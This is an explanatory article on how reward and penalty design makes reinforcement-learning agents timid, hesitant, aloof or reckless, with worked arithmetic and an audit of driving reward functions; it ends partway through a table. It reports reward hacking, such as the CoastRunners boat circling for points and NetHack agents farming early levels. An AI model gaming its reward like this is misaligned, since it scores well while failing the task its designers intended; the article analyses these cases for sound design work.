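# Timid, Hesitant, Aloof and Reckless Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning Agents

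## The four behaviours and how reward and penalty produce them

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Engineers use it to train robots, driving software, game players and language models. The trained program may stand still when it should move, go back and forth without getting anywhere, keep away from its goal or from other agents, or run into hazards that its designer wanted it to avoid. Often the cause is one reward or penalty that is much larger or smaller than the others, but the learning process can produce the same behaviour even when nothing is wrong with the rewards.

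### A robot in a corridor

A robot has to carry a parcel down a corridor of six squares, from square 1 to the delivery point on square 6. Square 4 is beside an open stairwell, and each time the robot rolls onto it, there is a one in ten chance that it falls down the stairs.

The agent is the robot's control program. At each time step it observes the state, here the number of the square, and chooses an action (forward, back or wait). The robot then ends up in a new state and the agent gets a number, called a reward if it is positive and a penalty if it is negative. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. Suppose the designer gives 10 for reaching square 6, −20 for a fall and 0 for everything else. An episode is one run from start to finish. It ends when the robot reaches a terminal state, either square 6 or the foot of the stairs, or when time runs out, say after 50 steps.

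The policy is the rule, learned in training, that the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. The return is the sum of rewards and penalties over an episode. A robot that always goes forward has a return of 10 nine times in ten and −20 one time in ten, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. A robot that always waits has a return of 0. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. For the robot that always goes forward, square 1 has a value of 7 and square 5, past the stairwell, has a value of 10. The agent trains over many episodes, performing clumsily in most of the early ones, and the algorithm shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher returns.

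Most algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the 10 points that arrive on the fifth move count for 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56 at the start. A fall on the third move keeps 81 percent of its weight. The expected return of crossing drops from 7 to 4.28, partly because the danger comes before the reward. The corridor sums below leave out discounting.

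### Timid and hesitant

An agent is timid if it gives up the task, or much of it, to avoid a hazard the designer would have accepted. Suppose the designer of the corridor robot wants to stress that falls are bad and raises the penalty from 20 to 100. The expected return from going forward is then 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Waiting still has a return of 0, so the best policy is to stay on square 1 until time runs out.

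Simulated cars do much the same. In *DriveMind* (2025), a comparison method that penalised collisions but did not reward progress produced cars that drove at near-zero speed. *RLVP* (2026) calls this outcome the inaction trap, in which the agent learns that doing nothing is the surest way to avoid penalties. Timidity can also be partial. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), the "fear-ghosts" Pacman agent survived for about 6,490 steps on average and scored 944 points, while another agent lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036.

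A common precaution is a step reward, a reward or penalty the agent gets for every time step it stays in an episode, whatever it does. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) added a small constant step penalty because its self-steering vessel, which faced a penalty of 2,000 for a collision, could otherwise get a return of zero by standing still in a safe place. In the corridor, with a step reward of −1, the robot loses 50 points by waiting for 50 steps. Even with a fall penalty of 100, crossing has an expected return of 0.9 × (10 − 5) + 0.1 × (−3 − 100) = −5.8, so the robot crosses.

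A hesitant agent pauses or reverses without making progress, although an acceptable action is available. The hesitant corridor robot rolls to square 3, then moves back and forth between squares 2 and 3 until step 50. With the original fall penalty of 20 and no step reward, this has a return of 0, compared with 7 for crossing, so it is a mistake under the robot's own reward function.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) reports almost exactly this behaviour. An agent had to cross a grid-world island to a goal without stepping into the water, which brought a penalty and ended the episode. Only the goal brought a reward. The agent explored at first, collected penalties and came to estimate low returns for every action in every cell, including the safe ones. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step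 limit, and did not reach the goal consistently. When the researchers added each cell's distance from the water to the agent's input, it learned to tell risky cells from safe ones and found the best route.

Timid and hesitant behaviour overlap. If the fall penalty is 100 and there is no step reward, waiting on square 1 and shuffling between squares 2 and 3 both have a return of 0, so which one the robot learns is a matter of chance. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes what roboticists call the "freezing robot problem", in which a robot in a crowd stops, or moves too conservatively, because most nearby actions appear risky. Stopping counts as hesitation if the robot has a usable gap, but not if people have boxed it in on all sides and it has no acceptable move.

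### Aloof and reckless

Aloof means keeping away from a goal or from other agents because staying out brings at least as much reward as engaging. In a version of the corridor without the stairwell, a heavy door stands in front of square 6, and only two robots together can push it open. Opening it earns 10, and a robot that pushes alone loses 2. If the other robot turns up with probability q, the expected reward for pushing is 10q − 2(1 − q), which is above zero only if q is more than one in six. Early in training, when both robots move almost at random, they will rarely meet at the door. Each may learn to stay away from it, and once both do, a robot that went back would push alone and lose 2.

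The reward and penalty come from a standard test of teamwork. *PAC* (2022) uses a version in which eight agents hunt eight prey on a small grid. Two agents must act together to capture a prey, which earns a reward of 10. The penalty for a failed attempt by one agent alone is either 0 or 2.

Penalties can also make an agent aloof towards people. *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018) varied the penalty that a social robot received for wrong predictions about an encounter, from 0 to 1. At high penalties the robot became reluctant to wave or offer a handshake and mostly waited. Lower penalties gave the most socially acceptable behaviour.

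Language models trained in groups have recently shown something similar. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports tests with the stag hunt, a game in which each player chooses between joining a hunt, which gives the best payoff if the others join too, and taking a smaller guaranteed payoff. As the agents trained on a collective reward, the share that joined the hunt fell from 98 to 56 percent. Nearly all of the agents' written reasoning came to mention the safety of the guaranteed payoff, while openly self-interested language did not increase. This fits the calculation in the door example better than it fits selfishness, though the change in reasoning may not have caused the change in choices.

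An agent is reckless if it accepts a hazard the designer would not have accepted. Suppose the stairwell is back, with its penalty of 20, the door is gone, and a side passage avoids the stairs but takes nine moves instead of five. Without a step reward, the detour has a return of 10 and the direct route has an expected return of 7, so the best policy is to take the detour. With the step reward of −1 that corrected the timid robot's behaviour, the detour's return falls to 10 − 9 = 1 and the direct route's to 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 23 = 2.2. The best policy is then to take the direct route past the stairwell, with a 10% chance of a fall on each delivery.

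Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, watched a simulated car go from cautious to risky driving within a single training run. The car lost 1 point for a collision and earned up to 0.4 points per step for speed, plus a little for keeping to the right, so three steps at top speed outweighed the collision penalty itself. In the first million time steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps, the rate had reached 0.85. The agent then learned to speed up and had more collisions, but the extra reward for speed more than made up for them.

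A penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the available rewards and other penalties. In one trial from the driving experiments in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), the penalty for a collision was larger than the penalty for leaving the road. The car drove off the road to get the smaller penalty and did not learn to avoid collisions. In *OptLayer* (2017), a simulated robot arm never learned to avoid the obstacle when the collision penalty was 20. With a penalty of 1,000, it collided less but hardly explored.

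### What the words compare

Whether an agent's behaviour counts as timid, hesitant, aloof or reckless depends on what its designer wanted, so the same driving can be a fault in one project and the aim of another. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set out to produce both "timid" and "aggressive" drivers for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. They learned the timid driver's reward weights from human judgements of which drives looked more timid. The resulting reward had a collision penalty of 2.4, compared with 0.5 in the game's default reward, and gave nothing for overtaking. The agent had fewer collisions, tried to overtake less often, and finished in a worse place than an agent with the default reward. It was not timid in the sense defined above, because its designers wanted a driver that keeps its distance, but an engineer who wanted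 to win races would have called it a failure.

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for these behaviours. Mani and colleagues call the agent that oscillated near its starting point "overly conservative" and "overly cautious". *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) uses "paranoia" for an agent's exaggerated expectation of penalties for attacking its own side, and traces it to an algorithm that learns from its own exploratory moves. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) uses "lazy" for a language model that outputs blanks and leaves the work to its partner, which is close to aloof. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) borrows the names of psychiatric disorders and places each agent by how far it deviates from a "healthy" one.

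Some definitions include a cause. A teaching note, 1Cademy's *Timid Behavior in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a timid agent as one that stagnates because its penalties are too many or too large relative to the main rewards. This fits the corridor robot with the penalty of 100, but it would be a poor starting point for repairing an idle robot, because anyone using it would assume the cause before investigating. Defining the terms by behaviour alone leaves the cause open and makes it possible to measure the strength of the behaviour on the policy itself.

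### Reward hacking and CoastRunners

A large group of these failures is usually called reward hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it using two reward functions, a proxy that the agent optimises and a true reward that expresses what the designer wants. Reward hacking happens when the agent scores well on the proxy and poorly on the true reward.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes the best-known example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others. The agent's reward, however, was the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the route and not from progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets,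 timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

This behaviour is reckless as defined above. The reward from the targets made up for any loss from fires and crashes, a trade that no one who wanted the boat to win the race would have accepted. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, add that the environment contributed to the problem as well as the reward function. The same scoring rule would probably not have produced a boat going in circles if the targets had been elsewhere or there had been no lagoon. A designer who reads the reward function without studying the environment can easily miss the problem.

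Reward hacking can also take less active forms. The social robot that stopped offering its hand hacked its reward by waiting. Dharna and colleagues also describe agents for the dungeon game NetHack that learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters for points instead of heading for the real goal at the bottom of the dungeon. Side rewards are a frequent cause. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes a sports game in which developers added a separate reward to encourage skating along the walls. The agents quickly stopped scoring goals and did that instead.

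The change can be abrupt. One experiment in *A Transdiagnostic Space* gave an agent a bonus for visiting a checkpoint. When the bonus was below a certain size, the agent ignored it and solved its task as usual. Above that size, the agent did nothing but collect the bonus, and its success at the task dropped to zero.

### Misspecified reward and learning failure

Mani's agent on the island did as badly by its own reward function as by the designer's wishes, so it was not hacking its reward. The same bad behaviour can therefore come from a misspecified reward, where the best policy under the reward function is not what the designer wants, or from a learning failure, where the agent does not find the best policy under its reward function.

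Two corridor robots can both stay on square 1 until time runs out, for different reasons. The robot with a fall penalty of 100 has learned the best policy for that penalty, and more training will only make it wait more reliably. The robot with a penalty of 20 is missing out on 7 points per episode, perhaps because it fell on its first few trips and stopped trying to cross. Halving the first robot's penalty to 50 fixes the problem, since crossing is then worth 9 − 5 = 4 points. The second robot's penalty was already workable, so the obvious thing to change is how it explores.

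Guessing the cause from an agent's behaviour is risky, because people tend to blame whatever they last edited. In the classroom exercise *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), students raise the reward for falling into a pit and watch the agent head for the pit. Over a range of these rewards, the distant goal is still worth more than the pit. The agent ends up in the pit because the pit is closer and falling in ends the episode before the agent has found the goal. The exercise therefore has students compute the best policy for the edited rewards and compare it with what the agent learned.

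## Working out what a reward function asks for before training

In a small environment, designers can compute the best policy for a reward function before training and check whether it is the policy they want. Most real environments are too large for this, but designers can still find many faults with a few sums on paper.

### A grid with two exits

The usual classroom example comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the third edition, the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* puts an agent in a grid four squares wide and three high:

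```
[       ] [       ] [       ] [  +1   ]
[       ] [ wall  ] [       ] [  -1   ]
[ start ] [       ] [       ] [       ]
```

The agent can move up, down, left or right. A move goes in the chosen direction 80 percent of the time and at right angles to it otherwise, with a 10 percent chance for each side. If the agent runs into a wall, it stays where it is. The two numbered squares on the right are exits, and reaching either one ends the episode. Every other square gives the same step reward, and the best policy depends on its value.

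To find the best policy, first work out the value of each square:

U(s) = R + max over moves a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′)

Here R is the step reward and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that move a leads from square s to square s′. The value of a square is the step reward plus the average value of wherever the best move leads. The value iteration algorithm starts with every value at zero, computes the right-hand side for each square, uses the results as the new values, and repeats until the values settle. In *MDP*, Hahsler's code version of the example, this took 58 rounds. The best move on each square is then the one that leads to the highest average value.

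| Step reward | Best policy | Resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even the bad one | Reckless |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to the good exit and risks slipping into the bad one | Reckless, if the designer minds the risk |
| −0.04 | Turns back from the bottom row and goes the long way round, but still makes a few risky moves | Ordinary caution |
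| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risk at all, even if that means pushing against a wall for many steps | Hesitant |
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits for ever | Aloof |

These figures are from the third edition. Solving the equations again gives about −1.65 and −0.45 for the two most negative bounds, but does not change the policies on either side of each bound.

At −0.04, the cautious policy is only slightly better than the more direct one. In *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) works through the third square of the bottom row, where the agent can either go up past the bad exit or turn back. Going up leads to squares worth 0.6323 on average, compared with 0.6511 for turning back. The longer route takes seven moves instead of three, for a gain of less than 0.02. This result would be hard to guess from the reward function alone.

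The policy that takes no risk behaves most oddly in the bottom right corner, directly below the bad exit. An agent that tries to go left from there may slip upwards, and over repeated attempts it ends up in the bad exit one time in nine. When the step reward is near −0.0221, the square to the left has a value of about 0.77, so slipping into the exit loses 1.77 points and the risk lowers the expected return by 1.77 / 9, or about 0.2. Pushing down against the bottom wall is completely safe, since the agent can only stay put or slip left. But it slips left only one time in ten, so getting out takes ten steps on average, about nine more than the risky way. At 0.022 points each, those nine steps also lose about 0.2. If the step penalty is any smaller, the agent does better to push against the wall, though an onlooker would think it was stuck.

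At the other extreme, the square to the left of the bad exit is one move from the bad exit and two from the good one. One attempt in five goes astray, so each move takes about 1.25 attempts. At a step reward of −1.65, the extra move to the good exit therefore loses about 2.06 points, slightly more than the 2 points between the exits. Two sets of notes for the same university course disagree about this square. Gao has the agent go up towards the good exit, while *Markov Decision Process* has it step straight into the bad one. *Markov Decision Process* is correct, because with a step reward of −2, stepping into the bad exit is worth about −3.6 and making for the good one about −3.9.

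Without a time limit or discounting, any positive step reward makes the agent avoid both exits, because the reward adds up for ever. Discounting raises the threshold above zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step reward of R collected for ever is worth 100R, so staying in the grid beats an exit worth 1 only when R is above about 0.01.

*Making Complex Decisions* mentions six more policies that are best somewhere in the table's gaps. *Exercise 17.7*, from an online collection of the textbook's exercises, asks for all the thresholds and hints at how to find them. The value of any fixed policy is the average reward at the exit plus R times the average number of steps, so plotting it against the step reward R gives a straight line. Slower policies have steeper lines. At each value of R, the best policy is the one with the highest line, so the thresholds are the points where the highest line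 changes.

A time limit can also change the best route. On the third square of the bottom row, an agent with only three steps left must go straight up to have any chance of reaching the good exit, while an agent with 100 steps left has time to go round. A designer who shortens episodes to save computing time may therefore get a more reckless agent without changing the rewards.

Checking the value of every square, including those the agent seldom visits, can also reveal faults that an average over episodes from the usual start would barely show. Hahsler compared the best policy at −0.04 with a simple handwritten one that always goes up and then turns right along the top. From the start, the handwritten policy averaged 0.699, only slightly below the best policy's 0.737. But from the bottom right corner, the handwritten policy goes up into the bad exit and averaged −0.867, while the best policy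 is worth 0.428 there.

### The break-even penalty

In a larger environment, designers can still work out single decisions. Suppose an agent can attempt something that earns a goal reward G, with a chance p of harm that brings a penalty C and ends the episode. If it declines, its best alternative is worth V. The attempt has an expected return of (1 − p)G − pC. The break-even penalty is the value of C that makes this equal to V:

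C∗ = ((1 − p)G − V) / p

The best policy is to take the risk if the penalty is smaller than C∗ and to decline if it is larger.

Whether a penalty is too large depends on what else the agent could do. For a goal worth 10 with a 5 percent chance of harm, the break-even penalty is 9.5 / 0.05 = 190 if the alternative is to idle for a return of 0. It drops to 3.5 / 0.05 = 70 if there is a safe detour worth 6, and rises to 19.5 / 0.05 = 390 if idling gives a return of V = −10. With a penalty of 100, the agent would take the detour in the second case and the risk in the other two. With a penalty of 250, it would idle in the first case but take the risk in the third.

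For the corridor robot, with its 10 percent chance of a fall, the break-even penalty is 90, so the robot crossed with a penalty of 50 and waited with a penalty of 100. If there is a step reward, G, C and V have to include the step rewards collected along the way. In the version with the side passage and a step reward of −1, a delivery by the direct route is worth 5, a fall loses 3 in step rewards plus the penalty, and the detour is worth 1. The break-even penalty is (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 3 − 1) / 0.1 = 32, so a penalty of 20 was too small to keep the robot away from the stairs. Any penalty above 32 would keep it away without making it idle, because the detour is always available and always worth more than waiting.

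Without a safe detour, a penalty can be too large as well as too small. A designer who would accept a 5 percent risk but not a 10 percent one, with a goal worth 10 and idling worth 0, needs a penalty between 90 and 190. The formula can also be turned round to find the largest risk worth taking under a given penalty:

p∗ = (G − V) / (G + C)

With a penalty of 20, p∗ is 10 / 30, so the best policy accepts any risk up to one in three. Rare but serious harms need very large penalties. If the designer wants the agent to refuse any risk above one in a thousand, the penalty has to be 9,990, even though the goal is worth only 10.

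The same calculation applies to a language model that can answer a question or decline, where p is the chance that the answer is wrong.

The p in the formula is the chance of harm over the whole attempt, which is easy to confuse with the chance of harm at each step. If a robot runs a 1 percent risk on each of 20 steps, its chance of harm over the attempt is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent, and the break-even penalty is 45. A designer who entered 0.01 would get a break-even penalty of 990, and setting the penalty anywhere near that would stop the robot from trying.

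The chance of harm also changes during training. A beginner that is harmed half the time has a break-even penalty of 10. A penalty of 100 is fine for a skilled agent with a 5 percent risk, but the beginner would do better to idle, and it would then improve little. Discounting has a smaller effect. In the corridor, a discount factor of 0.9 lowers the break-even penalty from 90 to about 73.

### When a crash is the best option

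The formula covers only accidental harm, but sometimes the best policy is to cause harm deliberately. Suppose a car needs 40 steps to reach its goal, and the rewards are −1 for each step, +10 for reaching the goal and −20 for crashing. Driving to the goal returns 10 − 40 = −30, while crashing immediately returns −20. If the episode can last 100 steps, standing still returns −100. The best policy is therefore to crash immediately, even though the designer rewarded the goal and penalised the crash.

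As in the grid's first policy, the agent takes a bad exit to stop losing points. The designer could make the goal the best option by raising the crash penalty above 30, raising the goal reward above 20, or lowering the step penalty below 0.75. Designers often add a step penalty to stop an agent from idling, so this sum is worth redoing whenever someone adds one or makes the route longer.

Discounting can hide the problem and create another. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 40 steps contribute about −9.85, the goal adds only 0.16 because it is so far off, and the trip to the goal returns about −9.7. Crashing still returns −20, so the car no longer crashes on purpose. But idling forever returns −10, so the difference between arriving and never arriving is now about 0.3 points, which a learning algorithm could easily miss.

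A reward function doesn't determine a best policy until the designer also chooses a discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward function but behave differently because they plan over different lengths of time. Its example is intensive care, where a unit that takes patients off ventilators more aggressively may be giving more weight to immediate changes in a patient's condition.

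### Scaling and shifting rewards

Whether a penalty of 100 is extreme depends on the size of the other rewards. If the corridor robot earned 1,000 for a delivery instead of 10, the break-even penalty would be 9,000, and a penalty of 100 would hardly matter.

Multiplying every reward and penalty by the same positive number does not change the best policy, because it multiplies every return by that number and keeps the policies in the same order. Humphrys proves this in *3-reward (or more) reward functions* for Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state, and compares it to changing the unit of measurement. A negative number would reverse the order. Changing a single reward can change the best policy. In an example from Humphrys, one action brings a series of good rewards immediately, while another gives them up for a better reward later. The first action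 is initially the best, but raising the later reward enough, with everything else fixed, makes the second one the best.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step often changes which policies are best. It adds the constant times the number of steps to each return, so longer episodes gain or lose more. W. Bradley Knox, in his lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, says that the best policies stay the same if all possible continuations from each state have the same length. This condition holds for tasks that run for a fixed time or never end, but not for most tasks in which a goal or a failure ends the episode. Humphrys treats the added constant as harmless, which is correct for an agent that carries on forever.

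In the original corridor, with 10 for a delivery and −20 for a fall, a designer might add 0.2 per step as a small bonus for staying upright. A robot that waits for all 50 steps then gets 10. A robot that crosses takes 4.8 steps on average, counting the trips that end in a fall, so its expected return rises only from 7 to 7.96, and waiting becomes the best policy. Any bonus above about 0.155 per step has the same effect. Because the 0.2 bonus is only one fiftieth of the delivery reward, a designer looking for unusually large numbers would miss the problem.

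Adding a constant to the reward once per episode does not change the best policy. For example, Hahsler's version of the grid does not apply the step penalty to the move into an exit, so every square's value is 0.04 higher than in the textbook, but the best policy is the same.

The scale of the rewards can affect learning even though it doesn't change the best policy. In many algorithms, larger rewards produce larger changes to the neural network at each update, which can make training unstable unless someone adjusts the settings. Some algorithms also clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Knox's lecture gives the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If staying put is worth 0, the best policy under these rewards accepts a collision risk of up to about one in a million. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1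 and 1, the collision's reward becomes −1 and the acceptable risk rises to one in two.

Other algorithms reward the agent for acting somewhat randomly, so that it keeps exploring. Yao and colleagues write this as an extra term in each step's reward, equal to a fixed weight λ times the randomness of the policy. Suppose a robot makes a single choice between crossing, worth 7, and waiting, worth 0. With λ = 10, the best policy under the extended reward crosses 67 percent of the time. If the designer multiplies the task rewards by ten and leaves λ alone, the best policy crosses 99.9 percent of the time. Two projects that use the same λ and the same rewards in different units can therefore produce agents that differ visibly in boldness.

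### An audit of reward functions for driving

Published reward functions often fail arithmetic checks as simple as these. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving software. They examined ten of the reward functions closely, writing to the original researchers for details the papers left out.

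For each reward function, they compared two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Presumably everyone with a stake would choose the parked car. Nine of the ten functions allowed the comparison (in the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible), and seven of those nine gave the drive that crashed a higher return.

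The function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point for each metre of progress. It subtracted at most 0.00002 points for collision damage and 2 for veering fully out of the lane. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashed halfway got about 501 points and a parked car got 0. Another function gave up to 5 points for every tenth of a second at a good speed and subtracted 10 for a collision, so the car could make up the penalty in a fifth of a second. It gave 601.5 points for crashing halfway and −50 for staying parked.

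A third function failed for the opposite reason. It deducted 50 points for a collision, but it also deducted points every second the car missed its target speed. A car that stayed parked until the time limit lost 3,711 points, while crashing gave a return of about 175. Even with a collision penalty of 1,000, crashing would still have scored better than parking. Lowering the penalty for standing still would have been the more natural fix.

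One of the seven functions comes from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. All seven functions give a safe arrival a higher return than a crash, so a car that can drive safely does best by arriving. But they also give a crash halfway a higher return than staying parked, so a car that cannot drive safely would still do better to set off, however high its risk of collision.

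A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still favour the wrong behaviour. Knox's lecture has a function that gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that arrives on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the function favours driving over staying parked. Most people would want the car to stay parked. By the break-even formula, the crash penalty would have to be more than 90 for staying parked to have the higher return.

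Knox and colleagues applied this second test to the two functions that had passed the first. They looked for the collision risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. This is p∗ calculated from the full return of each drive instead of the single rewards. One function, for crossing road junctions, subtracted 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and gave 1 for getting across. A successful crossing returned 0.8, staying parked returned −1 and a crash returned −10.1. The acceptable risk is therefore (0.8 + 1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or 16.5 percent, about one crossing in six. With crossings about 20 metres long, this comes to one collision every 110 metres. To rule out anything riskier than one collision in a thousand crossings, the penalty would have to be about 1,800.

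The other function, from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, penalised a collision by 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points, where v is the speed in metres per second. At the system's average speed, the penalty is more than 2,300 points. A successful trip returned about −31, and staying parked returned −120. The acceptable risk is 3.8 percent per trip, or about one collision per kilometre, since the trips were only about 40 metres long. The appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but its formula gives about −2,342, which matches the reported risk.

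For comparison, Knox and colleagues plotted estimates of how far American drivers travel between police-reported collisions, including a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. Under LeTS-Drive's reward function, the stricter of the two, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as those teenagers still gets a higher return from driving than from parking. The 2,000 figure depends on several assumptions about trip length and speed, but no plausible change to them would eliminate so large a difference.

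One practical objection to realistic collision penalties is that an agent crashes often early in training, so it may correctly learn not to drive and so never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but argue that the reward function should describe the task, regardless of the current agent's skill. Designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a low collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. This seems broadly right, though their paper does not test it.

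### The other checks

The audit has eight sanity checks, including comparing two drives and working out the acceptable risk. A reward function that fails either of these, or either of two others that concern shaping and loopholes, has a fault.

Shaping means adding rewards for behaviour that the designer thinks will help, on top of the rewards for results. Knox and colleagues found it in at least 13 of the 19 papers, including penalties for leaving the centre of the lane or for changing lanes at all. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the designers reported that their car did not take the best line through bends because it always tried to stay in the middle of the track. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight papers with shaping that the audit examined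 in detail used such a form or discussed whether shaping changed the best policy.

Knox's lecture gives a simple way to find such faults, which is to describe in words what the return adds up to. If an agent gets −1 per step until it reaches the goal, the return is minus the time taken, so the best policy is the fastest. If it gets 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 otherwise, the return is the number of steps towards the goal, which is limited only by the time available. In the corridor, a robot that went straight to the delivery point would get 5 points, while one that rolled forward and back between squares 1 and 2 for 50 steps would get 25. The second robot would look just like a hesitant one that had failed to learn, but it would be following the best policy for its rewards.

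The audit's suggested test for loopholes is to compare the return of a drive that includes some bad behaviour with the return of a written-down version that removes only that behaviour. If the drive with the bad behaviour scores higher, the reward function encourages that behaviour. Unlike the other calculations, this one usually needs a trained agent, because someone has to notice the behaviour first.

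Failing any of the remaining four checks counts as a warning. Two test whether the function leaves out something that matters, such as the passengers' comfort, or counts something twice, as when a collision penalty and a charge for repairs both apply to the same dent. Another tests whether a published description is complete. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, all of which other people need to repeat the calculations.

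The last warning sign is trial and error, where a designer trains an agent, looks at what it does, adjusts the rewards and trains again. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. The practice extends well beyond driving. In the lecture, Knox reports a later survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92 percent of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. Knox also describes experiments in which the reward functions that performed best with one learning setup were not the best with another. Trial and error can therefore produce rewards that make up for one algorithm's weaknesses and may stop working when the designer switches to a better algorithm.

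### What sums on paper miss

Comparing drives can reveal a fault in the reward function only if someone thought to include a drive that exposes it. Even if the CoastRunners designers had checked that finishing the race scored more than standing still, the boat would still have learned to circle in the lagoon. Value iteration avoids this problem on the grid because it considers every policy, but nobody can do that for a car in traffic.

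Knox and colleagues also made simplifications when calculating the audit's returns. They left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training, and assumed trips of one kilometre where a paper gave no length. They publish every assumption so that readers can try others, and they expect the broad results to hold. For functions that reward steady progress, discounting would not make crashing less attractive, because the penalty comes after the points for driving and would be discounted more. Discounting could matter more for functions with a large reward on arrival, as it did for the car 40 steps from its goal.

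Some reward functions are faulty because of what they measure. One natural way to reward progress is by the fraction of the route completed. Under this rule, a taxi that always stops halfway has the same expected return as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi, but they do not offer a finished formula that would fix the problem. Comparing a crash with a parked car would not reveal this fault.

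Designers also need a figure to compare the calculated acceptable risk with. The audit did not need a precise figure because its results were so far from any reasonable standard. To judge a function that tolerated one collision in 300,000 kilometres, a designer would have to know how much risk passengers, pedestrians and regulators accept, how serious the collisions are, and whose view counts for most. Knox and colleagues found no established method for measuring how well a reward function matches the interests of all these people.

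None of these calculations involves learning, so they cannot predict learning failures like those of Mani's agent on the island or the classroom agent that ended up in the pit.

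## Choosing the size of a penalty by training across a range

The break-even penalty shows where the best policy changes, but a designer seldom knows the chance of harm in advance, and the agent may not find the best policy. In practice, the designer can instead run a penalty sweep, which means training the same agent with several penalty sizes and comparing the results.

### Running a sweep

For the corridor robot, a designer might try fall penalties of 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. After 10, each value is about three times the previous one, because raising the penalty from 10 to 30 changes the robot's incentives far more than raising it from 980 to 1,000. The designer can then try more closely spaced values in the range where the robot's behaviour changes.

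A penalty of zero belongs in the sweep because a harm that ends the episode already deprives the agent of later reward. A robot that falls, for example, loses the 10 points it would have earned for the delivery. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes this option for simulated traffic, where the simulator removes a car that collides and gives it no penalty. Removal also avoids making the agent's estimates of its future return too pessimistic, which an explicit penalty can do.

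The designer trains several agents at each penalty value, each with a different random seed. A seed fixes the chance events in a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the agent's exploratory moves. Everything else stays the same, including the other rewards, the discount factor, the time limit, the amount of training and whether a harm ends the episode. The designer then runs every agent on fresh episodes and counts successes, harms and time-outs.

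The corridor robot's break-even penalty is 90. If every robot learned the best policy, those trained with penalties up to 30 would cross, and those trained with penalties of 100 or more would time out on every trip. If robots idled at a penalty of 10, that would suggest a learning failure.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) describes a sweep of this kind on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to reach a goal with two pillars in the way, whose size it could not observe. It lost points for each step inside a pillar but could pass straight through, so even policies that collided in 80 percent of episodes had success rates close to 100 percent. Hao instead sorted episodes into four outcomes, by whether the arm reached the goal and whether it hit a pillar.

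| Collision penalty per step | Agents trained | Average gap between arm and pillar | Safe arrivals, pillars as in training | Safe arrivals, widest pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |

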